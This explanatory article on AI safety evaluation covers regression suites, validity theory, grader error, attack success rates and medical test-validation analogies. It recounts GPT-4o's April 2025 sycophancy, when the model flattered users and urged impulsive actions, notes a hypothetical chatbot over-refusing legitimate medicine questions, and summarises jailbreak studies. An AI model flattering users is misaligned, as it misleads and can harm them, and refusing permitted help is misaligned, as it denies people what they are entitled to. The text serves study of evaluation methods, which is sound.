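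The researchers ran each wording once, at temperature zero, and used AI judges without human checks. They present the benchmark as a tool for regression testing, not for estimating how often incidents happen in use. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found similarly mixed results across eight releases. Attacks succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models, and less often against the newer Pixtral and Qwen models.

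In a small study published in April 2026, Chishti and colleagues looked for changes that matter to businesses building on someone else's model. They gave 25 coding prompts to seven Claude models, three to five times each. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable, while responses to tasks that required a strict output format varied more. Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its output in unrequested data.

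They also found that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security check the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change by the provider. With so few runs, ordinary randomness could explain the failure equally well, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell which it was. They also set their thresholds by intuition. The study shows that a deployer can run such checks, but not how common these regressions are.

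A developer could save a lot of testing if it could predict which cases an update would break. In August 2026, Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs, including the new model's confidence in its answer and how much its output probabilities differed from the old model's. They studied six updates to small open models, using multiple-choice, mathematics and programming questions. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Comparisons between the two versions helped more often on harder mathematics and code, but no warning sign was best throughout.

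The best results also depended on information that a firm would often lack. On one multiple-choice benchmark, confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 at picking out negative flips, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But this test included only questions the old model had answered correctly, and selecting those requires knowing the right answers. On the full set, the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Some of the programming results are based on as few as ten flips per update. For now, these signals can help a developer decide which answers to review, but they cannot replace rerunning the cases.

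### The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

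OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including ones to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model during training for replies that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

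Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's personality and of skills such as mathematics and coding. It also ran safety tests, asked experts to try the model, and carried out an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions. The automated test results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. According to four employees cited in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, users were also more likely to come back daily to this version, which staff called "HH".

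None of the tests in the release process tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Tests of problems such as hallucination and deception were used mainly to monitor progress.

Accounts differ on how clearly the experts warned the company. OpenAI says some testers found the model's behaviour slightly "off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. According to The Decoder, the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI released the model because users had responded positively, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

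A regression suite can detect regressions only in the behaviors it tests. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. A coverage audit that compared the release tests with the Model Spec could have found the gap before the update went out.

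The A/B test was a poor substitute because it measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. A regression test for sycophancy would also have needed a suitable baseline. The Decoder reports that the March version OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems, so a model could have been no worse than that version and still flattered its users.

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, down from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users.

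A year after the rollback, Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. In April 2026 it added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, asking for shorter replies. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of testing had shown "no regressions in the set of evaluations we ran". While investigating complaints about quality, the company ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for both models tested, and Anthropic withdrew the line four days after releasing it. The original statement was accurate only for the tests in that first set.

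### How test suites age

A suite can become less informative even if nobody changes it. One cause is saturation, when a model passes nearly every case. High scores are fine in a regression suite, but if the cases are very easy, a model can get noticeably worse at a task and still pass. OpenAI's "challenging prompts" were a response to saturation. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review company whose tests used short, single-step tasks and missed a new model's gains on longer ones. They could presumably miss a decline there too.

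Training can also weaken a suite. An obvious way to fix a failure is to train the model on the prompt that caused it or on similar prompts. If the same prompt stays in the suite, a pass may show only that the model has learned that prompt. Hossain and colleagues describe a spam filter that catches "Win a free iPhone now" but, after an update, misses "Win a free smartphone now". A developer can guard against this by writing several variants of each failing prompt and keeping some out of training.

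Suites of known attacks become outdated especially quickly because attackers adapt to each new model. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes an automated search for attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models. Attacks developed against other generations drew harmful content from Gemma 4 only 1.4 to 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 12.3 per cent for attacks developed against Gemma 4 itself. The study repeated each search only three times, but the difference is large. A developer that reran only the old attacks would have greatly underestimated how easily new ones could succeed.

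Changing the grader can make old and new scores impossible to compare. In the Gemma study, counting every non-refusal as a successful attack overstated the success rate by a factor of 2 to 3 for attacks used on the model they were developed against, and by a factor of 6 to 16 for attacks carried over from another generation. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After the company fixed such errors and gave the same model a less restrictive set-up, the score rose to 95 per cent.

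A developer that improves its grader should use the improved grader to rescore both versions of the model. It can do this even after retiring the old model if it kept that model's outputs. Adding test cases later is harder because the old model must still be available to answer them. When OpenAI created new tests for sensitive conversations in October 2025, it used them to compare the updated default model with the version from 15 August.

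### Known failures

Regression tests take little effort to set up and repeat. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and in its training material it recommends running the suite on a schedule and whenever someone changes the agent's instructions. In one of Anthropic's examples, an insurer checks that work on its customer portal does not put personal data in the system's logs. The insurer can run the same check after every change, and if it fails, engineers can see what went wrong and roughly when.

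The suite also needs cases in which the system should act. If the chatbot firm tests only prompts that the chatbot should refuse, a version that refuses everything will pass every test. Anthropic had to balance its web search tests this way, with some questions that required a search and others that Claude should answer from what it already knew.

A regression test is the right kind of evidence for the claim "this known failure has not returned", and a broad benchmark or an estimate of the overall failure rate would be a poor replacement. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of runs. If the failure has returned but occurs only 10 per cent of the time, the chance that every run passes is 90 per cent with one run, about 35 per cent with ten, and about 4 per cent with thirty.

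## When does a test score measure safety?

A regression test can show that the firm's chatbot still passes its self-harm prompts, but the firm probably wants to know whether the chatbot is safe for people who are thinking about self-harm. Psychologists have dealt with this kind of gap for about a century, because they cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They infer these properties, which they call constructs, from people's answers to test items. Harmlessness and robustness are constructs too. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) argues that people who evaluate AI should therefore borrow the social sciences' methods for checking a measurement.

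### From a construct to a number

Wallach and colleagues distinguish four levels of measurement. The first is the background concept, the loose set of meanings that people attach to a word such as "harmless". Researchers narrow it to an explicit definition, build an instrument (for a chatbot, the prompts and the grader) and use the instrument to produce individual measurements, which they usually combine into one number. In machine learning, people tend to build the instrument with little or no explicit definition of the concept.

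The chatbot firm could go wrong at any point along the way.

| Step | What the firm does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Decides to measure harmlessness in conversations about self-harm | Colleagues mean different things by "harmless" |
| Definition | Calls a reply harmless if it gives no information about methods | A cold or dismissive reply counts as harmless |
| Test items | Writes 50 prompts that ask for methods | Many worrying conversations never include such a request |
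| Grader | Has a language model label each reply | The grader flags a reply that tells the user to lock medicines away |
| Number | Reports the share of replies that pass | One reply per prompt misses failures that happen only sometimes |

Careful work at a later step of measurement, such as grading, cannot make up for a mistake at an earlier one, such as defining what to measure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, imagine a researcher who defines an undesirable reply as one containing the word "hibiscus". A grader could apply this precise definition perfectly, but the resulting score would have nothing to do with safety.

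Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how carefully researchers take these steps. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 22 per cent of the articles did not define what the benchmark was meant to measure. Of the definitions in the rest, 47.8 per cent were contested, and the reviewers mention "harmlessness" as a typical case. In 12.3 per cent of the articles, the researchers took all their test items from easily obtained data, and in another 27.0 per cent they took some. Only 17.1 per cent drew any items at random from a defined set of tasks, and only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

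These percentages are approximate. Agreement between experts was moderate (a kappa of 0.52) on the 46 articles that two of them reviewed. Most of the benchmarks test capabilities, but Yu and colleagues found similar gaps in their review of 210 safety benchmarks.

### Reliability and grader error

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. The firm can check it by running the same prompts again, writing a second set of similar prompts, or having a second grader label the same replies.

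When failures are rare, agreement between graders can be high by chance. If two graders each flag 3 per cent of replies at random, they will agree on about 94 per cent of replies, because both pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, would be about zero.

A perfectly reliable grader, one that gives the same verdicts every time, can still report the wrong failure rate. Suppose the chatbot writes 10,000 replies and 100 of them are harmful, a true failure rate of 1 per cent. The grader catches all 100, but it also flags 2 per cent of the 9,900 acceptable replies, which adds 198. The firm reports 298 failures, or 2.98 per cent, which is nearly three times the true rate. Two thirds of the flagged replies are acceptable. Running the grader again will give 2.98 per cent again, because it will make the same mistakes.

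Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula, which in the terms used here is:

reported failure rate = (share of harmful replies caught × true failure rate) + (share of acceptable replies wrongly flagged × (1 − true failure rate))

For the firm, the reported failure rate is (1.00 × 0.01) + (0.02 × 0.99) = 0.0298, or about 3 per cent. Grader error can also hide progress. If the firm halves the true failure rate to 0.5 per cent, the reported rate falls only to about 2.5 per cent. A chatbot that never gave a harmful reply would still have a reported failure rate of 2 per cent.

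To solve the formula for the true failure rate, the firm would need to know the grader's error rates precisely. It would infer a true rate of about 0.5 per cent if it believed that the grader wrongly flagged 2.5 per cent of acceptable replies, but 1.5 per cent if it believed that the grader wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent. To estimate the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point, staff would have to check about 3,000 acceptable replies by hand. Reading the 298 flagged replies and discarding the false alarms would be less work, but it would not find harmful replies that a less sensitive grader had missed, because those would be among the 9,702 it passed.

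Grader error matters even more in comparisons, because a grader may make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems on which half of all attacks succeed. The grader is 80 per cent accurate on both, yet it gives a success rate of 46 per cent for the first and 60 per cent for the second. This happens if it catches 76 per cent of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly flags 16 per cent of failed ones, but catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 30 per cent on the second. They also cite a real case in which two graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

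Grader error can make a reliable score misleading, and so can poor coverage. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can produce the same score every time while leaving out much of the construct it is meant to measure.

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Developers often summarise red teaming with an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that attackers achieved. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two such rates are comparable only if both estimate the same quantity and estimate it well. In many published comparisons, the rates estimate different quantities.

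Huang and colleagues compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2. One method, which varied the settings that control how the model picks its words, succeeded on 89 per cent of prompts. The other, which added an optimised string of characters to each prompt, succeeded on 31 per cent. But for the first method they sampled 392 replies per prompt, used another model to pick the most promising one, and counted a success if that reply was harmful. For the second they sampled only one reply. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of working on each try has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to testing a new drug by its two-year survival rate and the old drug by its three-year rate.

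They then reran the settings experiment. With one reply per prompt, the attack's success rate stayed at about 20 per cent under most settings. It rose substantially only when they gave the attack 49 tries and counted it as successful if any try worked.

Repeated tries can make an elaborate attack look better than it is. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaking methods with about 50 tries each and compared them with a single try of the plain prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain prompts 50 tries too, at a setting that makes replies more random, and succeeded on 83 per cent of the prompts. The best of the 17 methods reached 88 per cent on the same model. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the apparent advantage seems to come from the extra tries.

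An attack success rate over 392 tries is worth knowing, since a determined attacker may well try that often, but it shouldn't be compared with a rate based on one try. Two developers that each red-team their own model will usually differ in their attackers, the number of tries, the list of harmful goals and the grader. If one reports 5 per cent and the other 15 per cent, those figures don't show which model is safer. These differences don't matter for red teaming that aims only to find failures.

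### Content, criterion and construct validity

The standard account of the types of validity goes back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which grew out of an American Psychological Association committee on what test developers should investigate before publishing a test.

A test has *content validity* if its items fairly sample the domain the tester cares about. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts to break AI companies' usage policies, but these are a weak sample. One prompt under "adult content" asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten prompts on political activities and judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such prompts is poor evidence that a model is unsafe. A coverage audit gives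 some evidence of content validity, but it can count a harmless prompt under the right heading.

*Criterion validity* is the association between a test score and an outcome that someone cares about. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who tests whether workers can manipulate blocks only because the score predicts something else. The chatbot firm's validation study examines criterion validity by comparing prompt scores with real conversations. Psychologists call this predictive validity if the firm measures the outcome later, and concurrent validity if it measures both at about the same time.

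The criterion is itself a measurement and may be a poor one. The firm's staff can read conversations, but they can't see what a customer did afterwards. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, explains that checking one criterion requires another, and this could go on forever. Cronbach and Meehl thought that researchers could sometimes escape this problem. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, and physicists developed a theory of why they worked, so nobody would now correct a thermometer by touch. Similarly, an AI grader that developers first accept because it agrees with human reviewers might one day earn more trust than the reviewers. But it would need evidence beyond that agreement, such as greater consistency and a theory of why it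 works.

*Construct validity* is needed when no single outcome or set of items adequately represents the property, as with harmlessness. Cronbach and Meehl proposed stating how the property should relate to other things and then testing those predictions. If the firm's score measures harmlessness, it should fall when someone removes the chatbot's safety training, and it should not change when the firm rewrites the prompts with a different level of politeness or formality. If a prediction fails, something is wrong with the test, the theory or the experiment, and the researcher has to work out which.

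*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls two especially common kinds of prediction the core of construct validity in its original form. *Convergent validity* means that different tests of the same construct give similar results. *Discriminant validity* means that tests of different constructs give distinguishable results. If the firm had two harmlessness tests, they should rank several chatbots in a similar order, and neither ranking should simply repeat the order from a mathematics exam.

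Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), describes two threats to construct validity. A test can be too narrow, which he calls construct underrepresentation, as when a firm tests harmlessness only in English. It can also measure something irrelevant, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance, as when a history exam is so wordy that weak readers fail it despite knowing the history. Messick thought that every test has some of both.

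Messick also argued that the consequences of using a test are one aspect of its construct validity, though writers now often list "consequential validity" as a separate type. Suppose a public ranking of chatbots rewards them for refusing prompts about drugs. Developers train for the ranking, and chatbots start refusing people who ask whether two medicines are safe to take together. If this happened because the ranking contained no legitimate questions about drugs, Messick would count the harm against the ranking's validity. If an accurate test showed that a popular chatbot was dangerous and its owner withdrew it, the users' loss would be a matter of policy, not a fault in the test.

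### Is validity a property of the test?

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick went further and combined content, criteria and consequences in a single judgement about how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of the scores. Hathcoat reports that this view became dominant and that the main professional standards for educational and psychological testing adopted it. On this view, calling a safety benchmark "validated" is incomplete without specifying the interpretation and use. The same benchmark might support a comparison between two versions of a chatbot but not a claim about how often either harms its users.

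Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, defend the narrower view that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. In *Validity and Truth*, they argue that calling the interpretation "IQ scores measure intelligence" valid is only calling it true, so the word "valid" adds nothing. They would rather apply the word to the test, as most people who use tests already do. They accept that researchers gather evidence about interpretations, but they call this validation and distinguish it from validity, much as checking a statement is different from its being true.

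Another objection is that correlation alone does not show that a test measures something. Most scores correlate at least slightly with many things, so if correlation were enough, most tests would be valid for almost everything.

The narrower, causal view is hard to satisfy in AI safety because harmlessness may not exist as a single attribute. A chatbot could learn to refuse weapons requests from one part of its training and to respond well to distress from another, and the two behaviors might have nothing in common. An overall harmlessness score would then be invalid by Borsboom and colleagues' definition, though it might still predict complaints well enough to be useful. The interpretation-based view is more practical for judging safety claims because developers use one set of prompts to support several of them. But the causal view gives evaluators a good reason to ask what made a score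 improve.

### Safety scores and general capability

A model's score on a safety benchmark may rise because the model became more capable in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this with 26 chat models. From the models' scores on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, they extracted the single dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, with safety scores arranged so that higher meant safer.

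| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

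The top three safety benchmarks correlated with general capability at least as strongly as capability benchmarks correlated with one another (0.68 on average). A company could therefore train a larger model, see these scores rise and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". The bottom rows show the opposite pattern; for example, more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

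A score with a high correlation can still be relevant to safety. If a model gives fewer false answers about medicines, its users are safer, even if the only cause was a bigger model. The correlation does weaken the claim that the developer improved safety by more than general progress would have anyway. A low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because a score that varied at random would also have one.

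For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, to test for convergent and discriminant validity. Benchmarks that claimed to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Some of them may not measure the concept at all, or their developers may have defined it in different but reasonable ways. The correlations alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, a problem Cronbach and Meehl had already pointed out. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept.

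Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, the test of social bias, ranked models more as reasoning benchmarks do than as other bias benchmarks do. This fits the 2024 results, in which scores on BBQ questions with a clear answer in the text had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, while scores on the ambiguous ones had a negative correlation. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model, and a gain on it may reflect better reasoning with no reduction in bias.

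Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied four benchmarks for AI agents, with up to 22 models, and found that a safety score's correlation with capability can depend on how researchers calculate the score. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, while the share of safe records correctly labelled safe had a correlation of only 0.16. F1 also has a more basic flaw, because a program that labels every record "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

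Another of the four, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and Wang and colleagues count the remainder as safety. An agent that tries to do harm and fails therefore gets credit for being safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models and the second-worst score on a graduate-level science test, so incompetence may explain some of its apparent safety. AgentHarm also showed some convergent validity. Its correlation with a separate jailbreak test, adjusted for general knowledge, was 0.72 across 19 models, with a wide plausible range of 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the result supports using AgentHarm to measure such compliance, but not safety in general.

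Correlations measured across only a few models can easily mislead. Wang and colleagues at first found a strong trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge scores across seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (0.02). The 2024 finding still holds for particular benchmarks and scoring methods, but we can't assume it holds for a new one without measuring the correlation.

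### From "refuses harmful requests" to "is harmless"

Hathcoat describes an approach by the measurement theorist Michael Kane that helps with such problems. The person making a claim lists every inference between the score and the conclusion, then looks for evidence for each. Broader conclusions involve more inferences, so they need more evidence. A claim about the test prompts themselves needs little more than a sound grader. A claim about a measurable outcome, such as harmful replies per thousand conversations, also needs evidence that the score is associated with that outcome. A claim about a construct needs a defensible definition and evidence that the score tracks it.

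Suppose the firm sends its chatbot 200 harmful requests, the grader marks 196 replies as refusals, and the firm wants to announce that the chatbot is harmless. The firm is first inferring that the 196 replies were refusals. A grader that looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that" will also pass a reply that opens with such a phrase and then gives the instructions. Staff can check by reading a sample of the replies.

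Next, the firm has to generalize from these 200 requests to other harmful requests. If employees wrote them all in plain English, the result may not hold for requests in Polish, requests spread over several messages, or jailbreaks. The firm could sample from a wider range of requests, test with attackers who adapt, and report how many tries the attackers had. That evidence might support the claim that the chatbot usually refuses harmful requests.

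To claim that a chatbot is harmless because it refuses harmful requests, the firm must defend refusal as a definition of safety. Most jailbreaking studies use this definition, but Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers increasingly doubt it. As with a regression suite, the firm would need to add legitimate requests to catch a chatbot that refuses everything. Even then, it would have tested only how the chatbot responds to requests, and a chatbot can do harm without being asked to. In April 2025, GPT-4o flattered users and urged them towards impulsive actions, though most of them had made no harmful request for it to refuse.

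## How does a medical test come to be called validated?

The chatbot firm might buy a guardrail, a separate filter that blocks messages it classes as harmful. If the seller calls the filter validated, the firm still needs to know what the seller checked. Medical researchers split this question into three parts, because a laboratory can accurately measure a substance that has little to do with the disease, and a test can detect a disease without making anyone healthier.

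### Three questions about one test

*ACCE Reviews of Genetic Tests*, by Palomaki, McClain and Haddow, describes a framework that the Foundation for Blood Research developed with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Analytic validity* is a test's ability to measure the gene variant of interest accurately and reliably. *Clinical validity* is its ability to detect or predict the disorder. *Clinical utility* concerns the good and bad health outcomes of introducing the test into practice. The E in ACCE stands for ethical, legal and social implications. Reviewers have to specify the disorder, the people to be tested and the setting before they start on the framework's 44 questions.

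A test can do well on one question and poorly on another. In the ACCE review of tests for couples who might carry cystic fibrosis, laboratories correctly identified about 98 per cent of samples with a mutation and 99.7 per cent of samples without one. But the recommended panel of mutations could identify only 78 per cent of carrier couples among non-Hispanic white Americans and 42 per cent among African Americans. On utility, the reviewers found that the methods and data needed to judge the effect of screening did not exist, although professional bodies already had policies on offering it.

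Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020), in *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, adapted the scheme for wearable sensors and similar devices. In the verification of a step counter, for example, engineers put its motion sensor on a shaking bench and compare the readings with the known acceleration. In analytical validation, researchers compare the step count with an observer's count in a defined group of people. In clinical validation, they examine whether the count identifies, measures or predicts a meaningful state of health in the patients who will wear the device. Goldsack and colleagues treat clinical utility as a requirement beyond these three stages.

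They also warn against validating each new device by comparing it with the previous one, because errors can compound over several generations. An AI developer that approves a new grader because it agrees with the old one takes the same risk.

| Question | Step counter | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical validity | Does the count match an observer's? | Do the filter's labels match its written policy? |
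| Clinical validity | Does the count track the patient's illness? | Do its flags track harmful conversations among the firm's customers? |
| Clinical utility | Do patients do better when doctors use the count? | Do fewer people come to harm with the filter than without it? |

A validation study, as defined at the start, answers the question in the second row, which psychologists would call criterion validity. A seller could use the word "validated" after answering only the question in the first row. Even within medicine, some people in the drug industry use "validated" to mean that a product complies with quality guidelines, according to *Modernizing and designing evaluation frameworks for connected sensor technologies in medicine*.

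### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Three figures describe how well a filter separates harmful inputs from acceptable ones. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful inputs that it flags. *Specificity* is the share of acceptable inputs that it passes. *Positive predictive value* is the share of its flags that are correct, and it depends on the base rate as well as on the filter:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

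Suppose a filter has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent. The seller tests it on a benchmark in which half the inputs are harmful. The firm then uses it on customers' messages, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. For a million inputs of each kind, the results would be:

| | Benchmark | Customers' messages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs | 500,000 | 100 |
| Harmful inputs flagged | 475,000 | 95 |
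| Acceptable inputs | 500,000 | 999,900 |
| Acceptable inputs flagged | 5,000 | 9,999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 99.0% | 0.9% |

The seller could truthfully report that 99 per cent of the filter's flags were correct, even though more than 99 per cent of the flags the firm saw would be wrong. The firm could not detect this problem from overall accuracy either, because a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.99 per cent accurate on its customers' messages.

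A useful shortcut is the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate (the share of acceptable inputs wrongly flagged). For this filter it is 0.95 ÷ 0.01, or 95. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns tools that predict violent crime, gives the ratio a tool needs for half its flags to be correct. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the required ratio is 99, so the filter would fall just short. At a base rate of one in 10,000, it is 9,999. To reach that with the same sensitivity, the filter could wrongly flag only about one acceptable input in 10,500.

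A filter with a low predictive value can still be useful as a first step. Doctors often follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one, and the firm could send flagged messages to a second filter. If that filter were equally good and its errors were unrelated to the first filter's, about 47 per cent of the messages flagged by both would be harmful. Together the filters would miss about 10 of the 100 harmful messages, compared with 5 for the first filter alone. However, two filters trained on similar examples will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second would remove fewer of the first's false alarms.

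### Spectrum bias

The calculation above assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the filter moves from the benchmark to customers. In medicine they often change. Researchers might try out a cancer test on patients with advanced tumours and on healthy volunteers, who are easy to tell apart. Doctors then use it on people with small tumours and on people with other illnesses that resemble cancer. The test misses a larger share of the people with cancer and wrongly flags a larger share of those without it. This is *spectrum bias*, and it helps explain why doctors in the 1970s were at first optimistic about a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein associated with some cancers, and then lost faith in it.

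The effect can be large. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a meta-analysis of magnetic resonance imaging for ruptured breast implants, in which measured accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms. When a test is used in a lower-risk population, its sensitivity tends to fall and its specificity tends to rise, according to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016). Some researchers prefer the term "spectrum effect" to "spectrum bias" because the original figures may be correct for the people originally tested.

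UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching text, warns about studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately. Such studies tend to select clear-cut cases and cannot show how likely a person with a positive result is to have the disease. Most guardrail benchmarks have this design, since their makers collect attacks from one set of sources and harmless prompts from another.

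Another error arises when the people making the reference diagnosis already know the test result, or when the test and the diagnosis use some of the same information. The two will then agree more than they should. If the reference diagnosis is itself unreliable, the comparison measures agreement with that reference, so "sensitivity" and "specificity" are strictly the wrong words. A guardrail study that treats another AI model's labels as the truth has the same problem.

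### Surrogate endpoints

Researchers measure clinical utility by comparing what happens to people with and without the test or treatment. Deaths and strokes may take years to accumulate, so they often use a *surrogate endpoint*, a quicker measurement that they expect to predict the outcome. Blood pressure is a common surrogate for strokes.

A surrogate can mislead even when its link to the outcome looks obvious. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s doctors prescribed the drugs encainide and flecainide to suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then took patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed and randomly assigned them to stay on the drugs or take a placebo. More than twice as many died on the drugs as on the placebo, even though the drugs had improved the surrogate.

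For a guardrail, the obvious surrogate is the number of messages it blocks. That number can rise because the guardrail stops more harm, because more people attempt harm, or because the guardrail blocks more customers who need help.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software, and in 2021 its customers included 56 per cent of US hospitals and health systems. It developed a model to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

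In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), researchers checked the model at the University of Michigan's hospital system. They studied 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes, and a score of 6 or more counted as an alert. Their published counts give this table:

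| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases (a sensitivity of 33 per cent) and raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays. Its specificity was 83 per cent. Its positive predictive value was 12 per cent, so staff would have to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation reports that they would have to examine 109 if they re-examined patients at every alert to look for sepsis that would begin within four hours.

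The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

The alerts could have helped even fewer patients than these figures suggest, because doctors had often recognised sepsis themselves. Of the patients with sepsis whom the model missed, 60 per cent still received antibiotics in good time. Only 183 of the 6,971 stays with alerts, about one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis whose antibiotics were late.

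Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh thought this definition was not the one that matters to patients, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

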